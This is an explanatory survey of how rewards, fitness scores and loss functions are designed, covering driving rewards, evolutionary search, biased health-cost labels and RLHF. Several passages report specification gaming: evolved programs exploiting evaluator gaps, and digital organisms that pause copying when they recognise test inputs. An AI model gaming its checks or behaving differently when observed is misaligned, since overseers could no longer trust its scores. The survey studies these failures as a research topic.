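| Learnable loophole | Does it encourage the bad behaviour that the machine has learned? | The racing car stayed in the middle of the track |
| Missing attribute | Does it ignore an outcome that matters? | Passengers' comfort is easy to leave out |
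| Redundant attribute | Does it count an outcome twice? | A collision penalty and a repair bill can both include damage to the car |
| Trial-and-error design | Did the designer adjust it until the machine behaved well? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Incomplete description | Could somebody else reproduce the task? | 9 of 10 papers left out necessary details |

A reward that fails one of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

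The shaping in these papers included bonuses for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes or using the turn signal. A penalty for changing lanes may produce smooth driving on most days, but it also discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. One reward for the driving simulator CARLA gave a point for each metre travelled and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of speed gained. It subtracted at most 0.00002 for collision damage and 2 for leaving the lane. On a one-kilometre trip, the car that crashes halfway at 60 kilometres per hour scores about 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, and the parked car scores 0. The designers didn't want crashes,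 but they gave damage far too little weight to noticeably change the score.

Comparing pairs of trips can also reveal subtler mistakes. Suppose a taxi's reward includes the proportion of the route it completes. A taxi that always stops halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use the second.

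Trial and error is ordinary engineering, but a designer who adjusts a reward this way usually fits it to one learning algorithm, in one setting, after a short period of training. Nobody knows what the same reward will encourage when the machine trains for longer or drives somewhere else. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for reward shaping, and also when watching the machine teaches the designer something new about what people want.

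These findings describe research from several years ago and don't show how the software in today's driverless taxis works. At least one later program, EthicAR from 2025, avoids part of the problem by setting a separate limit on risk. The checks take only a few minutes of arithmetic and apply to any reward function.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

The third check uses the continuity axiom to find the point at which a reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked. Suppose a successful one-kilometre trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0, and a crash halfway scores −10 in total. If p is the chance of success at that point, then

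0 = 100p − 10(1 − p)

and p is 1/11. The reward approves of driving even if the car crashes on ten trips in every eleven. For each crash there is a tenth of a successful trip, plus the half-kilometre before the crash, which makes 0.6 kilometres of driving per crash.

The designer can also work backwards from an acceptable crash rate to the penalty for a crash. Suppose people would accept no more than one crash every 500,000 kilometres. At the point of indifference, 499,999.5 successful trips at 100 points each must balance one crash, so the crash must score −49,999,950, or roughly −50 million. A designer who picked −10 because it looked like a firm penalty would have made it about five million times too small.

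Even a large penalty for crashing can be too small. Under one of the two rewards that passed the second check, the car lost about 2,300 points for a crash at its average speed, 120 for standing still until time ran out, and about 31 for a successful trip. Because trips were 40 metres long, driving with one crash per kilometre scored about as well as standing still. This was still the most cautious of the nine rewards, although Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American would crash about 2,000 times less often. Under the other reward that passed, driving scored about as well as standing still even with a crash every 110 metres.

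These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths, but Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same conclusions. One of the nine rewards was for the racing game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every outcome in money so that the attributes share a unit. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If a one-kilometre trip is worth $10, the total reward for driving is positive as long as it kills fewer than one person per 1.16 million kilometres. American drivers travel roughly a hundred times that distance for each death.

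This doesn't prove that the government's figure is too low, because the test compares driving with staying parked, and a passenger who can't take a driverless taxi will usually take one with a driver. If both taxis offer the same trip, the one that crashes less earns the higher reward, whatever the size of the penalty. Beating a parked car is therefore only a minimum standard, and a sensible designer would also test the reward against an ordinary human driver.

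### When the car learns to stay parked

A penalty of 50 million creates a new problem, because an untrained car crashes often. If it crashes on every second trip, it averages about −25 million per trip, while a parked car gets 0. Parking is the better choice at that skill level, so the algorithm learns not to drive. The car then gets no more practice and never reaches the score of nearly 100 that a better driver would get.

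For a car that crashes once in N trips, driving beats staying parked only if the penalty is below 100 × (N − 1):

| Crashes | Driving beats parking if the penalty is below |
|---|---|
| 1 trip in 2 | 100 |
| 1 trip in 100 | 9,900 |
| 1 trip in 10,000 | 999,900 |
| 1 trip in 500,000 | 49,999,900 |

Knox and colleagues argue against keeping the penalty small for this reason, because the true reward describes the task and shouldn't depend on how well the current policy drives. A penalty that suits an unskilled policy will be far too lenient once the car drives better.

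One remedy is to begin with a reasonably good policy, such as one trained to imitate human drivers, before the car learns from rewards. Another is to start with a small penalty, below 100 in the table, and raise it one row at a time as the car improves, until it reaches its true value. If the penalty rises too quickly, the car parks again. The temporary penalties are a form of shaping, but they don't change the final task as long as the designer removes them completely. EthicAR's adjustable penalty for risk works in a similar way.

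Potential-based shaping gives the car useful feedback during a trip, but it adds the same amount to every policy's total, so the car's unskilled early driving still scores worse than staying parked.

Rare crashes are also hard to learn from. A car that crashes once in 500,000 trips could complete 100,000 without a crash, and its average score would then reflect no risk of crashing. A single crash in those 100,000 trips would lower the average by 500 points and make driving look far too dangerous. Simulators help because a designer can set up dangerous situations and replay them, though the designer must correct for how rarely they occur on real roads.

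Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the true return alongside the shaped one. This matters most when training ends early. If it stops while the penalty is still 9,900, the car has learned to accept a crash about once every 100 kilometres, and its training score won't show the problem.

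## Scoring candidates in evolutionary algorithms and neural networks

The single fitness score that guides an evolutionary algorithm does not show which part of a candidate's behaviour earned it, unlike the step-by-step rewards of a reinforcement learner.

### Vary, score, select

An evolutionary algorithm that designs a walking robot repeats a short loop:

1. Start with a few hundred control programs, most of them useless.
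2. Copy them with small random changes.
3. Run each copy in a simulator and give it a fitness score.
4. Keep the high scorers as parents, discard the rest and go back to step 2.

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) suggest the distance a legged robot walks before it falls as an intuitive score. A designer who uses this heuristic assumes that a robot that staggers two metres is closer to walking well than one that staggers one metre. A score that rewarded only crossing the room would give every early candidate a 0, the same problem that reward shaping addresses in reinforcement learning. Designers therefore tend to use graded scores, although a higher score does not always mean that a candidate is closer to the intended behaviour.

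### When a rising score leads nowhere

A fitness function is deceptive if candidates can keep improving their scores without getting closer to a solution. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull your fingers apart. You get out by pushing your fingers together, which a score for pulling them apart would never reward.

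They created the same problem in a simulated maze. A small neural network steered a robot, using six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the rough direction of the goal. The fitness score at the end of each run was

f = b − d

where d is the distance left to the goal and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. In the hard maze, some dead ends came close to the goal, while the real route first led away from it. Suppose b is 300. A robot stuck in a dead end 20 units from the goal scores 280, and a robot halfway along the right route, but 150 units from the goal, scores 150. Selection favours the one that is stuck.

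Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, scores a robot by how far it finishes from where other robots have finished:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest finishing points, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared, and dist is the squared distance between two points. With k = 3, a robot that finishes in the crowded dead end, at distances of 1, 2 and 2 units from its neighbours, scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. A robot that finishes in an empty corridor, at distances of 30, 30 and 60 units, scores 1,800. Once many robots have finished in a corridor, finishing there scores low.

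The two versions used the same evolutionary algorithm with the same settings, and a third version chose parents at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal:

| Maze | Fitness | Novelty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

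In the medium maze, selecting for closeness to the goal took an average of 56,334 test runs, compared with 18,274 when selecting for novelty. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Simulated two-legged robots selected for novelty walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance.

The last row of the table is a good reason not to conclude that designers should ignore their goals. With two walls missing, a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then succeeded only 5 times in 100 and fitness 2 times, a difference that could easily be chance. Novelty search needs surroundings that limit how many different things a candidate can do. It also doesn't tend to improve a solution once it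 has found one, so Lehman and Stanley suggest refining the most promising results with an ordinary objective.

Novelty search also depends on human aims, because someone has to know which differences between candidates matter. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it finished, which made sense because the goal was a place. When they described robots by their distance from the goal instead, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different corridors counted as the same. Rewarding any new behaviour is fine in a simulator but dangerous on a pavement, where new behaviour could include knocking people over.

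### High scores for the wrong thing

Deception leaves a designer with a poor result, which is at least obvious. Sometimes the score is excellent and the result is still useless. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 stories from researchers who had been surprised by what evolved, including these four:

| Aim | Score | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures that can move across land | Average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over |
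| Creatures that jump | Greatest height of the centre of gravity | In some runs, towers that never moved |
| A repaired sorting program | Tests of whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Software that brakes a plane landing on an aircraft carrier | Low mechanical stress on the plane, cable and pilot | Forces so large that the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero |

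Karl Sims, who bred the falling creatures in 1994, fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed. The problem was harder to fix in the jumping creatures. Their designer, Peter Krcah, changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures then scored almost ten times higher by toppling head first. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and the foot of the pole swung up into the air as they fell.

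The plane example needed a different fix, this time to the simulator. Low stress was a sensible goal, but the simulator rolled numbers too large for the computer's memory over to zero. An evolutionary algorithm receives the same perfect score whether the designer chose the wrong measure or the software calculated the right one incorrectly.

Charles Ofria encountered a failure that was harder to spot than a creature falling over. He was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to remove any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. He tested each mutant in isolation, always with the same inputs. Organisms evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then multiplied faster outside it. Making the test inputs random helped but didn't solve the problem, so he had to track the copying rate of whole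 family lines.

These stories can't show how often fitness functions go wrong, because Lehman and colleagues picked them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers also found a fix in most cases. But the group includes dozens of people who work in the field, and they think a gap between the intended aim and the actual score is probably the most common source of surprise.

### Selecting without fixed weights

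A designer who cares about several attributes could use a weighted sum of them as the fitness score, but a weighted sum can miss balanced options, and the designer has to get the weights right before the search begins. Pareto ranking doesn't need weights. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Candidates that no other candidate dominates get rank 1. The algorithm sets these aside, gives rank 2 to the candidates that no remaining candidate dominates, and so on.

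Suppose an algorithm is breeding controllers for the care robot and scores them out of ten for gentleness and speed:

| Controller | Gentleness | Speed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| R | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| S | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| T | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| U | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Selection favours the first rank and usually breaks ties in favour of candidates that differ from the rest, which keeps the population spread out.

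Ranking candidates by dominance works less well as the number of attributes grows. If m attributes vary independently, the chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, which is 50% for two attributes and about 0.2% for ten. With ten, almost every candidate has rank 1, so the ranking gives the search little guidance. Ranking on several attributes also doesn't prevent deception, as Lehman and Stanley point out, though progress on one attribute can sometimes help a population get past a dead end on another.

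Quality-diversity search keeps candidates of many different kinds. In MAP-Elites, a well-known version, the designer sorts candidates into cells by features that are neither good nor bad in themselves, such as the length of the robot's stride and how far it stands from the resident. The algorithm keeps the best candidate in each cell and compares a new candidate only with the one already in its cell. A clumsy long-stride controller can therefore be kept long enough to be improved, even if every short-stride controller currently scores higher. But the algorithm still needs a fitness score to choose the best candidate in each cell, so a loophole in that score can fill every cell with candidates that exploit it.

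Both methods give people a set of candidates to choose from, and their choice implies how much of one attribute they would trade for another. If the family picks Q over P, it gives up 3 points of gentleness for 4 of speed, so a point of speed must be worth at least 0.75 points of gentleness. Preferring Q to R means that a point of speed is worth at most 1.33. Like the people setting liver transplant policy, the family can see what is possible before it commits itself, which is much better than guessing weights in advance. But with 200 undominated controllers and five attributes, the family will probably want a formula to narrow them down, and that formula will need weights.

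### Language models that write the candidates

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to rewrite promising programs, because random changes usually break a program. The user supplies an evaluator, code that runs each new program and returns a score. The best programs become the starting point for the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several.

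The evaluator has to be automatic because a single experiment can involve thousands of programs. In the mode Georgiev and colleagues used most, each program is itself a search method that has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can.

A score can identify correct solutions and still give a search algorithm little help in finding them. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. The obvious score is the number of cylinders that touch, but it doesn't reflect how far apart the others are. Georgiev and colleagues got better results in less time with a score based on the distances between the cylinders.

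They also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which programs scored well by exploiting gaps in the evaluator. Some of these gaps came from checking a condition at a limited number of points when it was supposed to hold everywhere. For example, suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator checks it only at whole numbers. The function −sin²(πx) would pass because it is zero at every whole number, even though it is negative everywhere in between.

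*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes a program that received a high score because it returned a type of data the evaluator did not expect. Scores could also rise gradually through luck, without any real progress. The experts in the study spent months revising their instructions and evaluators as they discovered constraints they had not thought to write down.

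AlphaEvolve's open-source relatives, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve, also need evaluators. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a system that builds on this approach, advises users to design an "unhackable" evaluator by hand, which is sound advice but hard to follow.

Scoring candidates is most realistic where a computer can check the answer exactly. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses a system based on OpenEvolve to look for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without a forbidden pattern. A program can count the ones and check for the pattern mechanically. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to software for computing on encrypted data, and only correct programs with high scores go back into the pool. The paper also describes how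 MAP-Elites can preserve variety by sorting programs by features such as length and complexity. An evaluator for a considerate care robot would be much harder to write, because nobody has an exact test for considerate behavior.

### Why training needs a smooth score

A fitness score measures how good a candidate is but gives an evolutionary algorithm no information about how to improve it. Neural network training gets more information from its loss function, because it can calculate how a small change in each of the network's internal numbers would affect the loss. These numbers are also called weights, but they are unrelated to the importance of attributes.

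Take a model with a single internal number w that predicts a patient's medical costs, in thousands of dollars, as w times the number of prescriptions. If the patient has x = 2 prescriptions and actually costs y = 6, a common loss is the squared error:

L = (wx − y)²

With w = 1, the prediction is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss, or gradient, is

2x(wx − y) = 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16

The minus sign means that raising w would lower the loss, so training raises w slightly. If the step is 0.05 times the size of the slope, w rises from 1 to 1.8, the prediction becomes 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A large network may have billions of internal numbers, and one calculation gives the slope for each of them.

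Gradient-based training works only if small changes in the network affect the loss. Suppose a delivery robot's network gives the probability that a shape is a person, and the robot brakes if the probability is above 0.5. The designer wants to minimize missed pedestrians, but raising the probability for a real pedestrian from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the number of misses unchanged, so the slope is zero and doesn't show how to adjust the network. Designers therefore use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A standard choice for a real pedestrian is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives. This loss falls from 1.20 to 1.17 when p rises from 0.30 to 0.31.

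The stand-in and the aim can disagree. Suppose two networks look at the same three pedestrians:

| Network | Probabilities | Average loss | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.67 | 0 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.40 | 0.31 | 1 |

Network B has less than half the loss but would hit somebody. A designer can catch this after training by counting the misses on new images, since a count used only for testing doesn't need to be smooth. Both the loss and the count still depend on the labels, so if the labels record the wrong thing, a network with zero loss has learned the wrong thing.

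### Predicting cost in place of need

The best-known example of a wrong label comes from American health care. Hospitals offer patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who should get it. In 2019 the industry estimated that such software was applied to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of these tools using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

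The software scored patients by predicting their medical costs for the coming year. Costs are convenient because many data sets contain them and they need no cleaning, as Obermeyer told Scientific American for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Costs also rise with illness, and the programmes were partly meant to save money.

The score predicted cost well. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements showed the same gap, so it wasn't only due to how doctors recorded diagnoses.

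The two results are consistent because hospitals and doctors spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care, distrust and discrimination. A perfect cost predictor would therefore rank Black patients lower than equally ill White patients. Leaving race out of the software's inputs didn't prevent this. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the gap closed, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

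Doctors could also enrol patients with lower scores, but their choices corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked people at random within each band of scores.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors that differed only in their target. The table describes the 3% of patients to whom each one gave the highest scores:

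| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three predictors would score reasonably well on an ordinary accuracy test, but the third selects nearly twice the proportion of Black patients that the first does. The hospital could not have used any measure of accuracy to decide which target to choose, because each predictor is best at predicting its own target.

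### What followed

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is an impressive drop for a change to one column of data, but it slightly overstates the improvement because the new target included a prediction of health and the test counted illnesses. The number of conditions is also only a proxy for health, since mild arthritis can count as much as heart failure.

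New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, which owned the product, Impact Pro, and told it to show that the algorithm wasn't discriminatory or stop using it, according to Government Technology. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was highly predictive of cost, which was true, but predicting cost was the problem. Its better argument, reported in Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, was that the product also used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in people's care.

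Adding more data doesn't fix a bad target and can make matters worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) give the example of software that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives where there are far more police. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest, but may also be more likely to be arrested again for the same reason. Telling the software where people live therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that designers should leave out an input if, with the other inputs held constant, it is related to the proxy and the real target in opposite directions. Checking this requires some idea of how the real target behaves,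 and designers usually choose a proxy because they lack data on the real target.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method for detecting biased labels and choosing fairer ones. Its developers tested it on the health-cost case with a sample of 1,024 patients and the same three targets. They report that small samples were enough to identify the least biased target. A hospital could use the method before buying or building a system, but someone must still include a good target among the options.

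A 2024 federal rule forbids American hospitals from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include software for predicting risk and allocating resources, according to Fierce Healthcare. McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* explains that each hospital is responsible for its own use of a tool, whatever the developer's liability. A court struck down parts of the rule in 2025, but LeadingAge reports that those parts concerned the definition of sex discrimination.

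A hospital often can't inspect the workings of software it has bought. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer an audit that needs only the patients' data, the predictions and the actual outcomes. It groups patients who are similar in the ways that matter for predicting the outcome, then looks for errors within each group. They tried it on artificial data modelled on Obermeyer and colleagues' records, after converting the cost-based score into a prediction of illness. They could detect no error overall, because the score underestimated illness in the sickest third of the records and overestimated it in the rest, and these errors cancelled out. Black patients were over-represented in the sickest third, and even within that third the score treated them differently from White patients. The hospital has to choose which outcome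 to audit against, and the original software would have passed if the hospital had chosen costs.

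## Learning the score from human judgements and written principles

Most people can recognise a considerate robot or a helpful answer, but nobody has an exact test for either. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for learning a score from people's judgements instead of writing it by hand. The designer collects examples of what people do or prefer, and an algorithm looks for a score that would explain them.

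### Why comparisons are easier than ratings

A designer could ask people which of two answers is better instead of asking them to rate every answer from 1 to 5, because one person's 3 may be another's 4. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who wrote about it in 1927.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, to rate 50 paintings each and to compare the same paintings in pairs. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the experts' rankings reached 0.795 when based on comparisons and 0.697 when based on ratings. In a small study of image captions with eight raters, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that comparisons were also quicker than ratings.

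Comparisons don't show whether anything is good, though. If all 50 paintings are bad, comparing them only identifies the least bad. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the ratings on which their experts agreed most as fixed points for the scale. Two standard ways of turning the comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.28 points out of five without these fixed points and 0.16 with them.

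### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from what a person does instead of asking them questions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used a version of it to estimate the weights of simulated drivers. Its basic difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell explained in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward of zero for everything makes every action equally good, so it fits whatever a person does. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the person's real reward may not have that property.

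Collecting more data on a person's behaviour isn't enough to work out her rewards. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch assume that an observer knows exactly how often a person takes each action in each place, and that she takes better actions more often according to a known formula. Suppose there are 10 places with 4 actions in each, so the observer has to find 40 rewards. The probabilities of the four actions in each place add up to 1, so her behaviour provides only 30 independent facts. The observer can therefore choose 10 numbers freely, one for how good it is to be in each place. For example, if a resident walks to the garden every morning, her behaviour doesn't show whether she enjoys the walk or the garden.

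Watching her in a different environment can help. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates, is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. If the care home builds a shortcut to the garden and she still goes the long way, she probably likes walking.

All this assumes that she is reasonably good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. Suppose a resident with diabetes eats cake every afternoon. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

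- She wants cake, and she does what she wants.
- She wants to avoid cake, and she always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing in particular, and eats cake out of habit.

The resident's daughter would say that her mother wants to stay healthy but can't resist cake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations won't lead an algorithm to this one, because the three above are among the simplest and the daughter's is more complicated. Observing the resident in more situations doesn't rule out those three either. The designer has to add an assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake, because this can't be learned from behaviour alone.

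The argument about simplicity is partly informal, because the length of an explanation depends on the language it is written in. The result is also less bleak than it sounds, because people often agree about when somebody is acting against her own interests, and designers can use that agreement. This is still a moral judgement, but so is the choice to have an algorithm treat every habit as a preference.

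Most algorithms pick one of the rewards that fit the data and treat it as correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever does least badly under the worst reward that fits. Suppose the designer wants to know how much better one policy is than another, and the rewards that fit give differences anywhere from −1 to 5. The safest estimate is 2, because it can't be wrong by more than 3. If an error of 3 would be too large, the designer knows before the robot acts that the data are inadequate.

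### Training a reward model on comparisons

Developers of language models rely mainly on stated preferences. Their usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which all the leading laboratories use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). Paul Christiano and colleagues developed an influential version in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people compared short stretches of a machine's behaviour. It could work with feedback on as little as 1% of the machine's actions, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports. For a language model, the procedure is:

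1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
4. They train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

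P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer A. The gap between the scores should be ln 3, or about 1.1, if people prefer A 75% of the time, and ln 9, or about 2.2, if they prefer it 90% of the time. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change these percentages, so the scale has no fixed zero, just as with the paintings.

Training minimises the average of −ln(P), where P is the probability that the reward model assigned to the answer the person chose. When three people in four choose A, a score gap of 0 gives an average loss of 0.69, a gap of 1.1 gives 0.56 and a gap of 3 gives 0.80. The loss therefore penalises both overconfident and underconfident predictions.

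In the fourth step, if training finds the best possible policy, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × score)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting. Suppose A and B start out equally likely and the gap is ln 3. With β at 1, the trained model chooses A over B 75% of the time, just as people do. With β at 5, the odds are 3⁵ to 1, so it chooses A 99.6% of the time. Training can therefore turn a preference that a quarter of people reject into near certainty, and a high β also encourages the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

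### What the votes leave out

The Bradley–Terry formula treats a 75% preference for A over B as if one typical person were choosing with some random error. But the same figure can come from a population in which three quarters always choose A and the rest always choose B.

Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from getting A instead of B, and the other 40% lose 10. The average effect of choosing A is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

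so B is better on average by 3.4. If everybody votes for the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The votes contain no trace of the 10.

Mistakes would help. If each person chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own gains and losses, the 60% would pick A only about 73% of the time, while the 40% would hardly ever pick it. A would then win about 44% of comparisons, and B would score higher by about 0.25. People who care only slightly choose less consistently, so their choices reveal something about how much they care. But this works only for mild preferences, because the minority would vote almost exactly the same way if they lost 100 instead of 10.

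Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the realistic case of a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off. These customers prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves most users a few seconds of reading, but the few who need the grant don't find out how they could afford college.

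Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough reward model, this kind of training ranks answers by Borda count. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. Here, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the alternatives. The ranking follows because, at the lowest loss, each answer's predicted average win rate against its rivals equals its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted rate, answers that win more often get higher scores.

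A Borda winner tends to be an answer that most people find acceptable, which is often what a developer wants. Halpern and colleagues mention the usual criticism that it favours bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate. The winner also depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, so A wins when these are the only two answers. If B′, a slightly clumsier version of B, is added, everybody prefers B to B′, and the people who prefer B to A also prefer B′ to A. B then has the highest Borda score, even though 60% of people still prefer A to B.

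| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against B′ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| B′ | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody has to define how similar two answers must be to count as close neighbours.

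Annotators can also gain by lying, as voters can in a Borda election. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so improving its predictions for some pairs can make them worse for others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that some reward models can score an answer lower than one that everyone thinks is worse.

Numerical ratings would preserve the size of people's gains and losses, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a score to such ratings in the standard way recovers the average. But this requires everybody to use the same unit, and it gives more influence to people who exaggerate.

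Their own method still learns from comparisons, but it learns a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on a data set in which half the comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, with no labels to show the reward model which standard applied. They then used it to score safe and harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. One version of the new method did so 32.1% of the time when it used the average of each range, but only 13.4% when it used a score near the bottom. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. A wide range is a sign that people disagree or are judging by different standards, and a cautious system can avoid answers with wide ranges.

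### How much the average person can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage as distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the trained model achieves. A distortion of 2 means people get half the average utility they could have had. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter, here written η, measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. When η is 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 to her over one worth 0 about 99.3% of the time.

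If each person makes only one comparison, every training method has a worst-case distortion of at least

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η)

which is about 2.5 when η is 5. For large η, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice this bound, even with no penalty for drifting. When the model also has to stay close to its original behaviour, the worst case can grow exponentially with η.

Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF, comes close to the lower bound. Without using a reward model, it trains a language model whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against any rival's. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, as in the example with Ann, Ben and Cal, such a model gives each answer a third of the time.

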